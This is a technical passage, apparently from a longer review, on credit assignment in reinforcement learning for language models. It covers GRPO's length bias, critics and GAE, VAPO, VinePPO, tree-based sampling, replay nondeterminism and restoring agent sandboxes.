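Wei and colleagues prove that the variance with uniform credit is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of actions and $C$ bounds the average squared gradient of a single action's log-probability. Near-certain tokens contribute much less to this variance than uncertain ones. They also measured the noise scale of GRPO in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. Lengthening the tasks from 5 to 200 actions raised the noise scale from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. In these tasks, then, noise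 grew roughly in proportion to length, increasing 41 and 28 times when the task became 40 times as long. Unlike a control policy, however, a language model makes a real choice at only a minority of steps.

### Dividing by length in GRPO

The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, which in effect divides the response's advantage by its length. If two correct answers have an advantage of +1 and lengths of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, each token's share of the advantage is 0.001 in the short answer and 0.0001 in the long one. Penalties are divided in the same way, so training favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

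GRPO's division by response length changes the credit for individual decisions as well as the preferred length. Suppose a model chooses between two methods that each succeed half the time. Successful answers take 1,000 tokens with either method. Failed answers take 1,000 tokens with the first method but 10,000 with the second, because the model keeps trying. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a baseline of 0.5, the average credit per token is zero for the first method. For the second, it is half of 0.5/1,000 minus half of 0.5/10,000, or +0.000225. GRPO therefore reinforces the second method only because its failed answers are longer, which reduces the penalty on each token.

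*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and suggested that it may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer. Its corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. The paper also found the length bias in several open-source implementations of PPO, so it doesn't come from using a group baseline.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it pushes response length down when most answers are correct and up when most are wrong. These effects usually balance within a step, so the paper considers the bias in GRPO "not very significant". It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens.

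Two other experiments provide indirect evidence. Samineni and colleagues found that their simpler method produced longer outputs when they trained on both correct and incorrect responses than on correct ones alone. This is consistent with the length bias, although penalising wrong answers could lengthen responses for other reasons. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends with and without the length bias.

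Removing the division also makes long responses contribute more of the noise, because a 10,000-token response then adds ten times as many terms to the update as a 1,000-token response. The corrected gradient is right on average, but a biased gradient with less noise can sometimes do better in a small batch.

### How GAE uses a critic

Neither correction lets GRPO identify which tokens in a response mattered. A critic could do so, but its estimates may be inaccurate, and $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation controls how heavily PPO relies on them.

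Suppose the only reward $R$ comes at the end, and $D$ tokens remain, including the one that needs credit. One way to estimate its advantage is to compare the critic's estimate before the token with its estimate $k$ tokens later:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

A small $k$ isolates the token's own effect but depends on two estimates from the critic being accurate. A large $k$ includes the effects of many later tokens. At $k=D$, the response is over and the actual reward replaces the later estimate, giving $R-V(s_t)$. GAE takes a weighted average of all these comparisons:

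$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=1}^{D}w_k\,\hat A_t^{(k)},\qquad w_k=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1} & \text{if } k<D\\ \lambda^{D-1} & \text{if } k=D\end{cases}$$

This rearranges the earlier sum of $\delta$ terms. At the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, the comparison one token ahead gets 5% of the weight, the next gets 4.75%, and so on, for an average lookahead of about 20 tokens. A reward 100 tokens away keeps only about 0.6% of its direct weight, and one 1,000 tokens away keeps essentially none. The credit for early tokens in a long response therefore depends almost entirely on the critic.

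With a perfect critic, $\lambda=0$ would be ideal. If a response contains $N$ equally important decisions, uniform credit has a variance of up to 0.25 at each one. Setting $\lambda=1$ removes the variance from earlier decisions but not from later ones, which cuts the variance by about half on average. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves only the decision's own advantage, with a variance of $0.25/N$. A critic therefore gives large gains only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

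A poor critic reverses the order. Suppose its estimate stays at 0.5 for most of a failed response and drops to 0 only in the last few tokens, much as in the plots from the Sequence-Level PPO experiments. At $\lambda=0.95$, tokens hundreds of positions before the drop get almost no credit or blame. At $\lambda=1$, they all get the same credit, −0.5.

The choice of $\lambda$ can also affect the critic's training. PPO normally trains the critic to predict $\hat A_t+V(s_t)$, which at $\lambda=0.95$ consists mostly of the critic's own estimates over the next few dozen tokens. The final reward then affects the value estimates at early tokens only over many updates, and errors in later estimates can spread to earlier ones.

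### DeepSeek's case against critics

*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did much worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it at $\lambda=1$. DeepSeek concluded that PPO could compete with GRPO, but only with extra tuning and a second large network.

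With a critic that varies little within a response, PPO at $\lambda=1$ is almost the same method as GRPO, apart from where the baseline comes from, so the near-tie doesn't show that accurate token-level credit is useless. The comparison does show how badly PPO can do when its credit depends on a critic that isn't good enough.

DeepSeek also argues that long reasoning makes values inherently hard to predict. A model that reflects on its work may revise or contradict earlier steps, so a partial response is weaker evidence of the final reward.

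A partial response can be valued even if the model may later revise it, because the value function already accounts for revisions. This is why a mistake that the model usually catches has only a small negative advantage. If early text is almost useless for predicting the result, early tokens deserve little credit, and later tokens must determine the outcome. Critics are still likely to struggle, because they have to learn how likely the model is to recover, which can depend on a small detail among thousands of tokens.

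*DeepSeek-R1* raises a separate problem with PPO's KL penalty, which may discourage the model from reasoning at length. The penalty is part of the reward at every token, so a longer response can accumulate a larger total penalty.

### Repairing the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) examines why PPO fails on long reasoning. When the researchers applied standard PPO, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. They traced the problem to how PPO initialises and trains its critic.

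PPO for language models commonly starts the critic as a copy of a reward model. The reward model is trained only on finished responses and tends to score incomplete ones lower, so the critic's estimates rise as a response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning improves. GAE credits each rise to the preceding tokens. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token, for example, then at $\lambda=0.95$ each early token gets an unearned advantage of about +0.02. Yuan and colleagues found that this bias was strongest at the start of responses, and they attribute the collapse in length to it.

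Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

- Before reinforcement learning begins, it freezes the policy, samples responses and trains the critic to predict their actual final rewards. The best results came from 100 steps of this pretraining, with lower scores at both 50 and 150.
- During reinforcement learning, it uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains at $\lambda=1$, so every token's target is the actual final reward, while the policy can use a lower value to reduce noise.

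With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a limit of 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6% on AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was mostly confined to mathematics, which made up most of the training data. On graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, at 49.4% to VC-PPO's 48.8%.

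The researchers also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

This is better evidence for token-level credit than the comparison with GRPO, because it changes only how training uses the critic's estimates. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has almost no direct weight for most tokens, so the critic must have learned something useful about the middle of a response. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite in RLHF, where every reduction in $\lambda$ lowered the reward. The repaired critic is a likely reason for the difference, though the tasks and response lengths also differed.

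Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method. They kept the pretrained critic and its separate $\lambda$, and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response's length $l$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha=0.05$, GAE's average look-ahead is about 5% of the response length. For a 1,000-token response, $\lambda=0.98$ and the look-ahead is 50 tokens. For a 10,000-token response, $\lambda=0.998$ and the look-ahead is 500 tokens.

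Yue and colleagues motivate the change by noting how quickly the final reward fades at $\lambda=0.95$, but their formula doesn't restore it for early tokens. At the first token of a long response, the reward's direct weight is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or two billionths. The formula does lengthen the distance over which GAE compares the critic's estimates. A comparison across 500 tokens can capture the effect of a whole line of reasoning, while one across 20 tokens may cover only a sentence.

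VAPO scored 60% on AIME 2024 with the same base model that gave 50% with DAPO and 5% with standard PPO. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Component removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Critic pretraining | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33 |
| Length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Wider upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
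| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |
| None | 60 |

The three changes to how VAPO trains and uses its critic matter most. But part of its ten-point lead over DAPO comes from training the model to imitate its own correct responses. Without that training, the lead is four points.

### Critics in 2026

GRPO and similar methods are still the default for language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), partly because a full-sized critic doubles the memory the models need. But several groups have returned to critics. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that reasons in text before it estimates a value, instead of producing a number in one step. This might help it judge whether an argument can still succeed, but generating text for each estimate takes more compute.

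Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, trained ordinary critics for models with up to 397 billion parameters. They found that a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses has few correct long responses to learn from. In their 35-billion-parameter model, only 5% of responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct at the start of training, compared with 62% late in training. They therefore pretrained their critic on responses from policies of different strengths, which made its early predictions more accurate.

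They also found that the critic's newly added output layer, with just 2,048 parameters, produced over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates. Clipping the total gradient at the norm usual for policies therefore also shrank the updates to the rest of the network. They initialized the output layer with smaller weights and raised the clipping limit, although raising the limit didn't noticeably reduce the critic's final prediction error.

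On the largest model, Shen and colleagues' method averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, against 85.1% for a modern version of GRPO. On the 35-billion-parameter model, it averaged 80.5% on seven benchmarks, against 76.4% for GRPO. Part of the second gap comes from using the critic to choose prompts of suitable difficulty, since the method scored 79.0% without this selection. Both methods sampled several responses per prompt, so GRPO already had a baseline for each prompt, and the remaining gain plausibly comes from differences in credit within responses. But Shen and colleagues didn't test how much results vary between training runs, and the GRPO runs on these models used an additional method to control entropy. Each training step took 27–40% longer with the critic.

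Shen and colleagues relied less on their critic than VAPO did. They used the same length-dependent formula with $\alpha=1.5$, which gives the actual reward about half the weight even at the first token.

The batch-size experiments of Wei and colleagues help explain when a critic is worth having. PPO's critic reduces noise, but its errors add bias. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but not this bias, so PPO should lead when batches are small and GRPO should catch up as they grow. This usually happened across more than 1,200 training runs.

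On the pendulum task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ grew with the length of the task. It was 4 trajectories for tasks of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions, and 65,536 for 200 actions. PPO with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1.5 kept up with GRPO for longer because it depended less on the critic.

On single-response mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO version beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and above. For agents using a command-line terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The critics had access to reference answers or the task's grading tests, which the policy didn't see, so a critic without them might do less well. The mathematics and terminal experiments also used different models and tasks, so the fact that agents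 needed a larger batch for GRPO to match PPO can't be attributed to length alone.

With the critic's computation included, PPO with 128 terminal trajectories per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 trajectories, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

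## Measuring a step by restarting from it

Training software can measure a step's value by sampling continuations from it, as Math-Shepherd does to label steps, instead of relying on a critic's prediction. For a single response, this only requires feeding the prompt and the text so far back into the model. The "vine" variant of an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization, also branched extra trajectories from intermediate states, but Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that few reinforcement-learning environments could return to the middle of an episode. In text generation, it is always possible to return to an earlier point in a response because the state is just the text. This doesn't hold for agents that use outside tools, because their state includes more than the text.

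### The VinePPO algorithm

VinePPO keeps PPO's clipped update and replaces the critic with sampling:

1. The model writes a response, and the software splits it into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
2. At each boundary $s_t$, the current model writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$. Their average reward estimates the value:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k)$$

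3. The credit for a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, $\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$, and every token in the step gets this credit. After the last step, the response's actual reward replaces the estimate.
4. The model trains on the original response only. The software discards the continuations, because it has no credit for their individual steps.

In the earlier algebra problem with $K=9$, suppose 2 of 9 continuations from the prompt are right, 5 of 9 are right after the helpful substitution, and none are right after the lost minus sign. The estimated advantage is 5/9 − 2/9 = +0.33 for the substitution and 0 − 5/9 = −0.56 for the lost sign. The true advantages are +0.35 and −0.55.

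Estimates from nine continuations are often less accurate than this. If a step has no effect and the true value is 0.5 before and after it, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24. About 48% of such steps get a credit of at least 0.22, positive or negative. These errors average to zero, so the expected gradient is correct even with $K=1$. They also disappear once the result is settled, because a step gets exactly zero credit if every continuation succeeds both before and after it. Uniform credit would keep rewarding every remaining token.

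The value estimated between two neighbouring steps affects the credit of both, so an unlucky set of continuations lowers the first step's credit and raises the second's by the same amount. In one example from the VinePPO paper, a model adds two fractions. Simplifying the second fraction gets −0.3 and combining the two gets +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues consider neither step meaningfully wrong or insightful. Underestimating the value between the steps would produce this pattern, but so would a real drop in the model's chance of answering correctly.

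### Results against PPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on the training solutions of MATH and GSM8K, then ran reinforcement learning on the same problems. Each method sampled eight responses per question in each of eight passes through the data, with at most 1,024 tokens per response. They tuned PPO's settings extensively and reused them for VinePPO, which ran with $K=9$, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated values.

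VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. Its updates were slower but more useful, as these figures for MATH show:

| | DeepSeekMath 7B | RhoMath 1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 312 | 80 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 583 | 380 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 2.8 times | 9 times |
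| Reduction in wall-clock time | 1.51 times | 3.0 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, VinePPO took one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, which would make it only 1.9 times faster overall. The reported speedup is 3.0 times, so VinePPO's early steps must have been faster than its average.

With RhoMath, accuracy rose as $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9, and training with $K = 9$ also converged soonest in wall-clock time. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy, which suggests that it memorised less. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, where responses were most varied, PPO's training diverged but VinePPO's did not.

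### What PPO's critic had learned

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step and treated their average reward as the step's true value. The standard error of this average is at most about 0.03. The predictions of PPO's critic explained 70–90% of the variance in these values, so the critic looked accurate by this standard measure.

The VinePPO paper then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. VinePPO's estimates identified the best step far more reliably.

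Both results can hold because most of the variance may be between problems. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.35 across problems, but only 0.15 across the steps of responses to the same problem. A critic that predicted only each problem's average success rate would explain 0.35²/(0.35² + 0.15²), or 84%, of the variance. But it could not help choose between two steps in the same solution, which credit assignment requires.

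The critic's errors also grew later in a response, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed. By the end of training, 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, compared with 70–90% of VinePPO's throughout training. An estimate from nine continuations is rarely that accurate when the true value is near 0.5, so VinePPO's accurate estimates must come mainly from steps where success was nearly certain or nearly impossible. The audit covers standard PPO critics, and the pretrained critics described earlier might rank steps better.

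Another experiment suggests that predicting credit from text may be difficult. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations at each step of solutions by Qwen3 models. They measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the solution's own final answer, right or wrong, and called a step consequential if the change clearly exceeded 0.1. Only about 2% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps were consequential, and the share was even lower in its longer thinking mode.

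Steps that changed the chance of a correct answer could look just like steps that had no effect. In one geometry solution, a general suggestion to check the problem setup had no effect, while a similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised the chance from 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues fine-tuned critics to identify the steps that mattered from the text. The critics reached about half of the highest score possible given measurement noise on responses with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on responses with right answers.

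### Fewer restarts and shared continuations

The number of extra tokens VinePPO generates grows with the square of response length, because a longer response has more step boundaries and needs longer continuations from them. With $K$ continuations per boundary and steps of $\ell$ tokens, a response of $L$ tokens needs roughly $KL^2/(2\ell)$ extra tokens. With nine continuations and 50-token steps, a 400-token response needs 14,400 extra tokens, 36 times its own length. A 20,000-token response needs 36 million, or 1,800 times its own length. Even for measurement alone, Du and colleagues left out thinking-mode responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, to save computation.

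*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by restarting less often. SPO-chain, its method for short responses, starts a new segment after every five tokens to which the model gave a probability below 90%. It samples nine continuations at each boundary and applies the segment's credit only to those uncertain tokens. Restarting after every two uncertain tokens worked only slightly better than after every five, while restarting after every 100 worked much worse.

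With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, SPO-chain scored 56.7% and GRPO scored 45.7%. When Guo and colleagues trained GRPO on only the uncertain tokens, still with uniform credit, its score rose to 53.6%. This change closed about 8 points of the 11-point gap without any restarts.

For longer responses, SPO-tree also trains on the continuations. The model writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, for 216 finished responses. A segment's value is the average reward of the finished responses that contain it. Its credit is that value minus the average for the six segments that share its starting point. If 60% of the responses containing a segment succeed and the average for its group is 40%, its credit is +0.2.

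Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a context limit of 2,000 tokens, later raised to 4,000, and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

| Context limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the token limit rises, so the model mainly learned to reach answers in fewer tokens. The comparison also favours SPO-tree because it trained only on uncertain tokens, while GRPO trained on all of them.

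Guo and colleagues call VinePPO impractical for long reasoning, but their three-layer tree also has a problem with long responses. Its first two layers used 600-token segments, so in a 20,000-token response they would cover only the first 1,200 tokens, and the remaining 18,800 would all get the same credit. Longer segments would spread the restarts further through the response but make every credit coarser.

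Other tree methods differ mainly in where they branch. According to *BRIAR* (2026), TreeRL branches at high-entropy tokens, while TreeRPO compares alternative steps. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a branch from a random point takes about half as much compute as a full response. Four responses with six branches each therefore take about as much compute as 16 separate responses but provide 28 final rewards.

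Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoid restarts entirely. Several responses to the same prompt often begin with the same tokens, so an ordinary GRPO group already forms a tree. Their method, TEMPO, estimates the value of a shared beginning as the average reward of the responses that contain it, and sets the advantage to

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

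Suppose three of six responses are right, and all three are among the four that begin with the same token. The estimated value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 at that token, which adds 0.25 to the numerator. Once a response has diverged from all the others, its estimated value stays constant and every later token gets the ordinary GRPO advantage.

This requires no extra generation, but responses to the same prompt usually diverge early, so TEMPO can't locate a mistake in the middle of a long solution. At a branching token, the correction also adds to a GRPO signal that already contains the advantage on average, so that token gets roughly double weight. With Qwen3-4B, six responses per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens, TEMPO scored 91.0% on MATH, against 87.6% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster. These gains are surprisingly large for a change that affects so few tokens.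 *LEAF* (2026) applies a similar method to models that process speech.

### The price of the continuations

A better update may still be a poor use of computation if the same computation could produce many ordinary updates. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. They cut each response at five fixed positions, sampled four continuations from each, and added the resulting credit to GRPO's advantage. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, so GRPO alone could run for 584 updates with the tokens that the combined method used for 50.

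The sampled credit led by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but trailed by 7.8 points with the same training time and by 14.3 with the same number of generated tokens. The gap is smaller at equal training time because a GPU can generate many continuations in parallel faster than it can train on them.

Using one continuation per cut reduced these deficits to 2.2 and 6.8 points. With four continuations, sampling noise accounted for only 4% of the squared size of the average update, so the extra continuations had little benefit. None of the four finer-credit variants that Singh and colleagues tried beat GRPO, even with equal training time.

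This doesn't directly contradict the VinePPO results, since Kazemnejad and colleagues measured their time savings against PPO. They also made 16 gradient updates on each batch of 512 responses, which spread the work of generating the continuations over more updates. The main runs by Singh and colleagues made one update per batch. Those runs were also short, taking well under an hour on one GPU. Sampled credit could be more useful late in training, when further ordinary updates bring little improvement.

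Another limitation is that sampling works best on problems the model already solves fairly often. If a solution requires ten correct choices in a row and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Nine continuations sampled from before a correct first choice and nine from after it will almost always all fail, so the choice will get zero credit. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of such choices, and argues for learned critics that predict the logarithm of the value.

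### Feeding text back is not an exact replay

Restarting from text restores the words but not the exact computation. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token, and feeding the text back recomputes them. The recomputed results differ slightly because computers round as they add, and the order of the additions depends on how the GPU groups its work. Zhang therefore treats feeding the text back, resuming from the model's stored state, and restoring an external environment as three different operations.

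Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on credit for individual tokens. Matteson selected tokens in GSM8K solutions where the model had been close to choosing a different one, sampled continuations after the chosen token and after the best alternative, and used the difference in success rates as the chosen token's credit.

Matteson computed each credit three times with the same random seeds. The first two computations resumed from the stored state, and the third cleared that state and re-fed the text. The table shows how often the credit's sign (positive, negative or zero) in the second and third computations differed from the first, among tokens with at least one non-zero estimate. It also shows how much their sets of "critical tokens", those with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, overlapped with the first set, where 1 means the sets were identical.

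| Setting | Sign changed, repeat | Sign changed, re-fed | Overlap, repeat | Overlap, re-fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 continuations | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Same model, 8 continuations | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Same model, 16 continuations | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Same model, 1 continuation, no random sampling | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| A GRPO-trained 7B model, 4 continuations | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
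| Phi-4-mini, 4 continuations | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, deterministic kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Re-feeding changed the sign of the credit 14 to 28 percentage points more often than an identical repeat did. Most changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit, and switches between positive and negative were much rarer. In the main setting, the average error was −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero.

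The shared random seeds probably explain much of the gap. A tiny numerical difference can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the continuation then differs too. Re-feeding therefore has much the same effect as drawing new continuations, and with only four per option, new draws will often change the sign of a small credit. The exception is the setting without random sampling, where the numerical differences alone changed the results.

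VinePPO averages over many steps and responses, so errors of this kind should largely cancel. A method that selects critical tokens is more sensitive to them, because a small error can move a token across the selection threshold. Even identical repeats produced somewhat different selections, so a single estimate from a few continuations is unreliable with or without re-feeding.

Deterministic kernels, which add numbers in the same order however the GPU groups its work, made all three results identical for all 395 tokens tested, but slowed computation somewhat. Matteson recommends these kernels, which other people developed, as the first choice. Where they aren't available, Matteson recommends resuming the stored state and develops a tool for saving such states. Some software already resumes the stored state automatically when it restarts from recent text. The study covers only grade-school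 problems and closely contested tokens, and it doesn't compare re-fed runs with each other, so how much they vary is unknown.

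## Random environments and hidden state

A single response can restart from its text because nothing else affects the task. An agent's success also depends on servers, files and people outside the model. Its final reward can vary for four reasons:

| Source of uncertainty | Example | New with agents? | Do repeated attempts average it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sampling | It picks method A or method B | No | Yes, though these choices are what credit should measure |
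| Random replies from the environment | A web request times out | Yes | Yes |
| State the model can't see | A setting in a file it hasn't opened | Largely | Not if every attempt starts from the same hidden state |
| An unreliable grader | A judge gives the same answer different scores | No, but more common | Random errors do, systematic ones don't |

Random replies and hidden state are easy to confuse because both make an environment's responses hard for the model to predict. If a request timed out by chance, retrying may work, but if the service closed last week, retrying will never work. Zhang's many examples of randomness include web pages that load differently for different visitors, programs that depend on which of two processes finishes first, and unpredictable users. The many examples of hidden state include databases that show an agent only the results of its queries and web pages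 that depend on session data that never appears in the text.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write the probability of an agent's interaction with its tools as a product that separates the model's choices from the environment's replies. With $h_k$ for the transcript before turn $k$, $a_k$ for the model's action and $o_k$ for the reply,

$$P(\tau\mid x)=\prod_k \pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

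Training can change only the first factor, but the replies still affect the reward and therefore the credit of the tokens the model wrote.

### A tool that fails a quarter of the time

In the earlier example, method A led to success 80% of the time and method B 20%. Suppose that after either method, the outcome depends only on the model's later reasoning. If we add a final tool call that fails 25% of the time regardless of what the model did, the chance of success falls to 60% after A and 15% after B. The starting value falls to 0.375, so A's advantage falls from 0.30 to 0.225.

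The reward's variance now divides as follows:

| Source | Reliable tool | Unreliable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of A or B | 0.090 (36%) | 0.051 (22%) |
| The model's later reasoning | 0.160 (64%) | 0.090 (38%) |
| The tool call | 0 | 0.094 (40%) |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.234 |

The tool affects the reward only when the model's work is right, which happens half the time. In those cases, the expected reward just before the call is 0.75, so the call changes it by +0.25 if it works and −0.75 if it fails. The square of this change averages 0.1875, or 0.094 once we include the half of cases where the tool has no effect. The tool's random outcome therefore accounts for 40% of the reward's total variance of 0.234.

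A group baseline can't separate this luck from skill. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and in one of the failures the model did everything right before the tool failed. GRPO gives that attempt the same advantage of −0.5 as the other two failures, because it calculates advantages only from the rewards. This is common after A, where 20% of attempts fail through the model's own errors and another 20% fail because of the tool. The baseline does cancel out luck that affects the whole group equally. If the server is down for all four attempts, every advantage is zero.

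Averaging over more trajectories solves the problem, because the tool fails equally often after A and B. A's average credit still approaches +0.225, but comparing A with B to the same relative accuracy takes about twice as many trajectories as before.

Repeating only the tool call is more efficient. If the model's work was right, three repeats will all fail only 1.6% of the time, so one unlucky failure is easy to recognise. Averaging the reward over $K$ independent calls divides the tool's contribution to the variance by $K$. However, each repeat must start from the environment's state before the original call.

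### What a restart has to restore

An agent's commands can edit files, install packages and start programs. Feeding the transcript back into the model doesn't undo these changes. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why files and running programs must be restored to an earlier state together. Restoring only the files may leave a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the program may leave it with files that have changed since its state was saved.

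They measured the cost of saving and restoring a coding agent's sandbox during a search that often returned to earlier steps:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, a virtual-machine sandbox | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, another | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying files and repeating earlier actions | no full snapshot | 14,200 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox is faster because it stores only what changed. An average step changed about 12% of the program memory and 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox also saves while the model is writing its next action, so the agent doesn't wait. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of total time with the other systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

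Even the slower snapshots take little time compared with running the continuations. For a 60-turn task that takes 12 minutes, running nine continuations from every turn requires 540 restores. At E2B's speed, the restores take under four minutes in total, while the continuations take about 54 hours of agent time, spread across many machines.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the disk changes and the matching transcript after each turn. Its coding agents can't leave programs running in the background, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk, and program memory doesn't need to be saved. When the first attempts at a task fail, the model reads the test results, picks a turn to return to, and writes a new action for it.

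Training Qwen3.8-27B this way took 2.28 hours per step, against 3.77 for GRPO, and gave better results on three benchmarks:

| | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 |

These gains are weak evidence about credit assignment, because SPROUT uses restarts mainly to find successes. When both first attempts fail, a successful branch gets an advantage of 1 and a failed branch gets 0, with no estimate of what any single turn contributed. Much of the benefit also seems to come from the suggested actions. In a test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of DeepSWE tasks with the full method, 49.6% when it restarted without a suggested action, and 42.5% with a single attempt. The restarts without suggestions also tried fewer branches than the full method, which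 may explain part of the gap.

Without snapshots, software can rebuild a sandbox by running the recorded commands again. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, did this for 708 branches of software-repair attempts. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% returned the same success or error code as before. This is good evidence that replay works for such tasks, though a repeated command can return the same code and still produce different output.

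The continuations were less repeatable, even when the same model produced them and always chose its most likely token. About half of one model's branches diverged from the original run, as did over 90% of another's. Rounding differences within the model, which Matteson measured for single responses, can therefore change a continuation even when the sandbox is correct.

Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox can't reset a live website, unsend an email or erase a person's memory of the conversation. Branches that share an account also share its rate limit, the cap on how many requests a service accepts, so a later branch can fail only because an earlier one used up the allowance.

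Developers can replace the outside world with a resettable simulation, but errors in the simulation can then cause errors in credit assignment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated text environments, warns that a simulator can drift during a long run and mislead the agent. It also cites evidence that language models playing users are too cooperative, which makes agents look more capable than they are.

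### Sharing random events between branches

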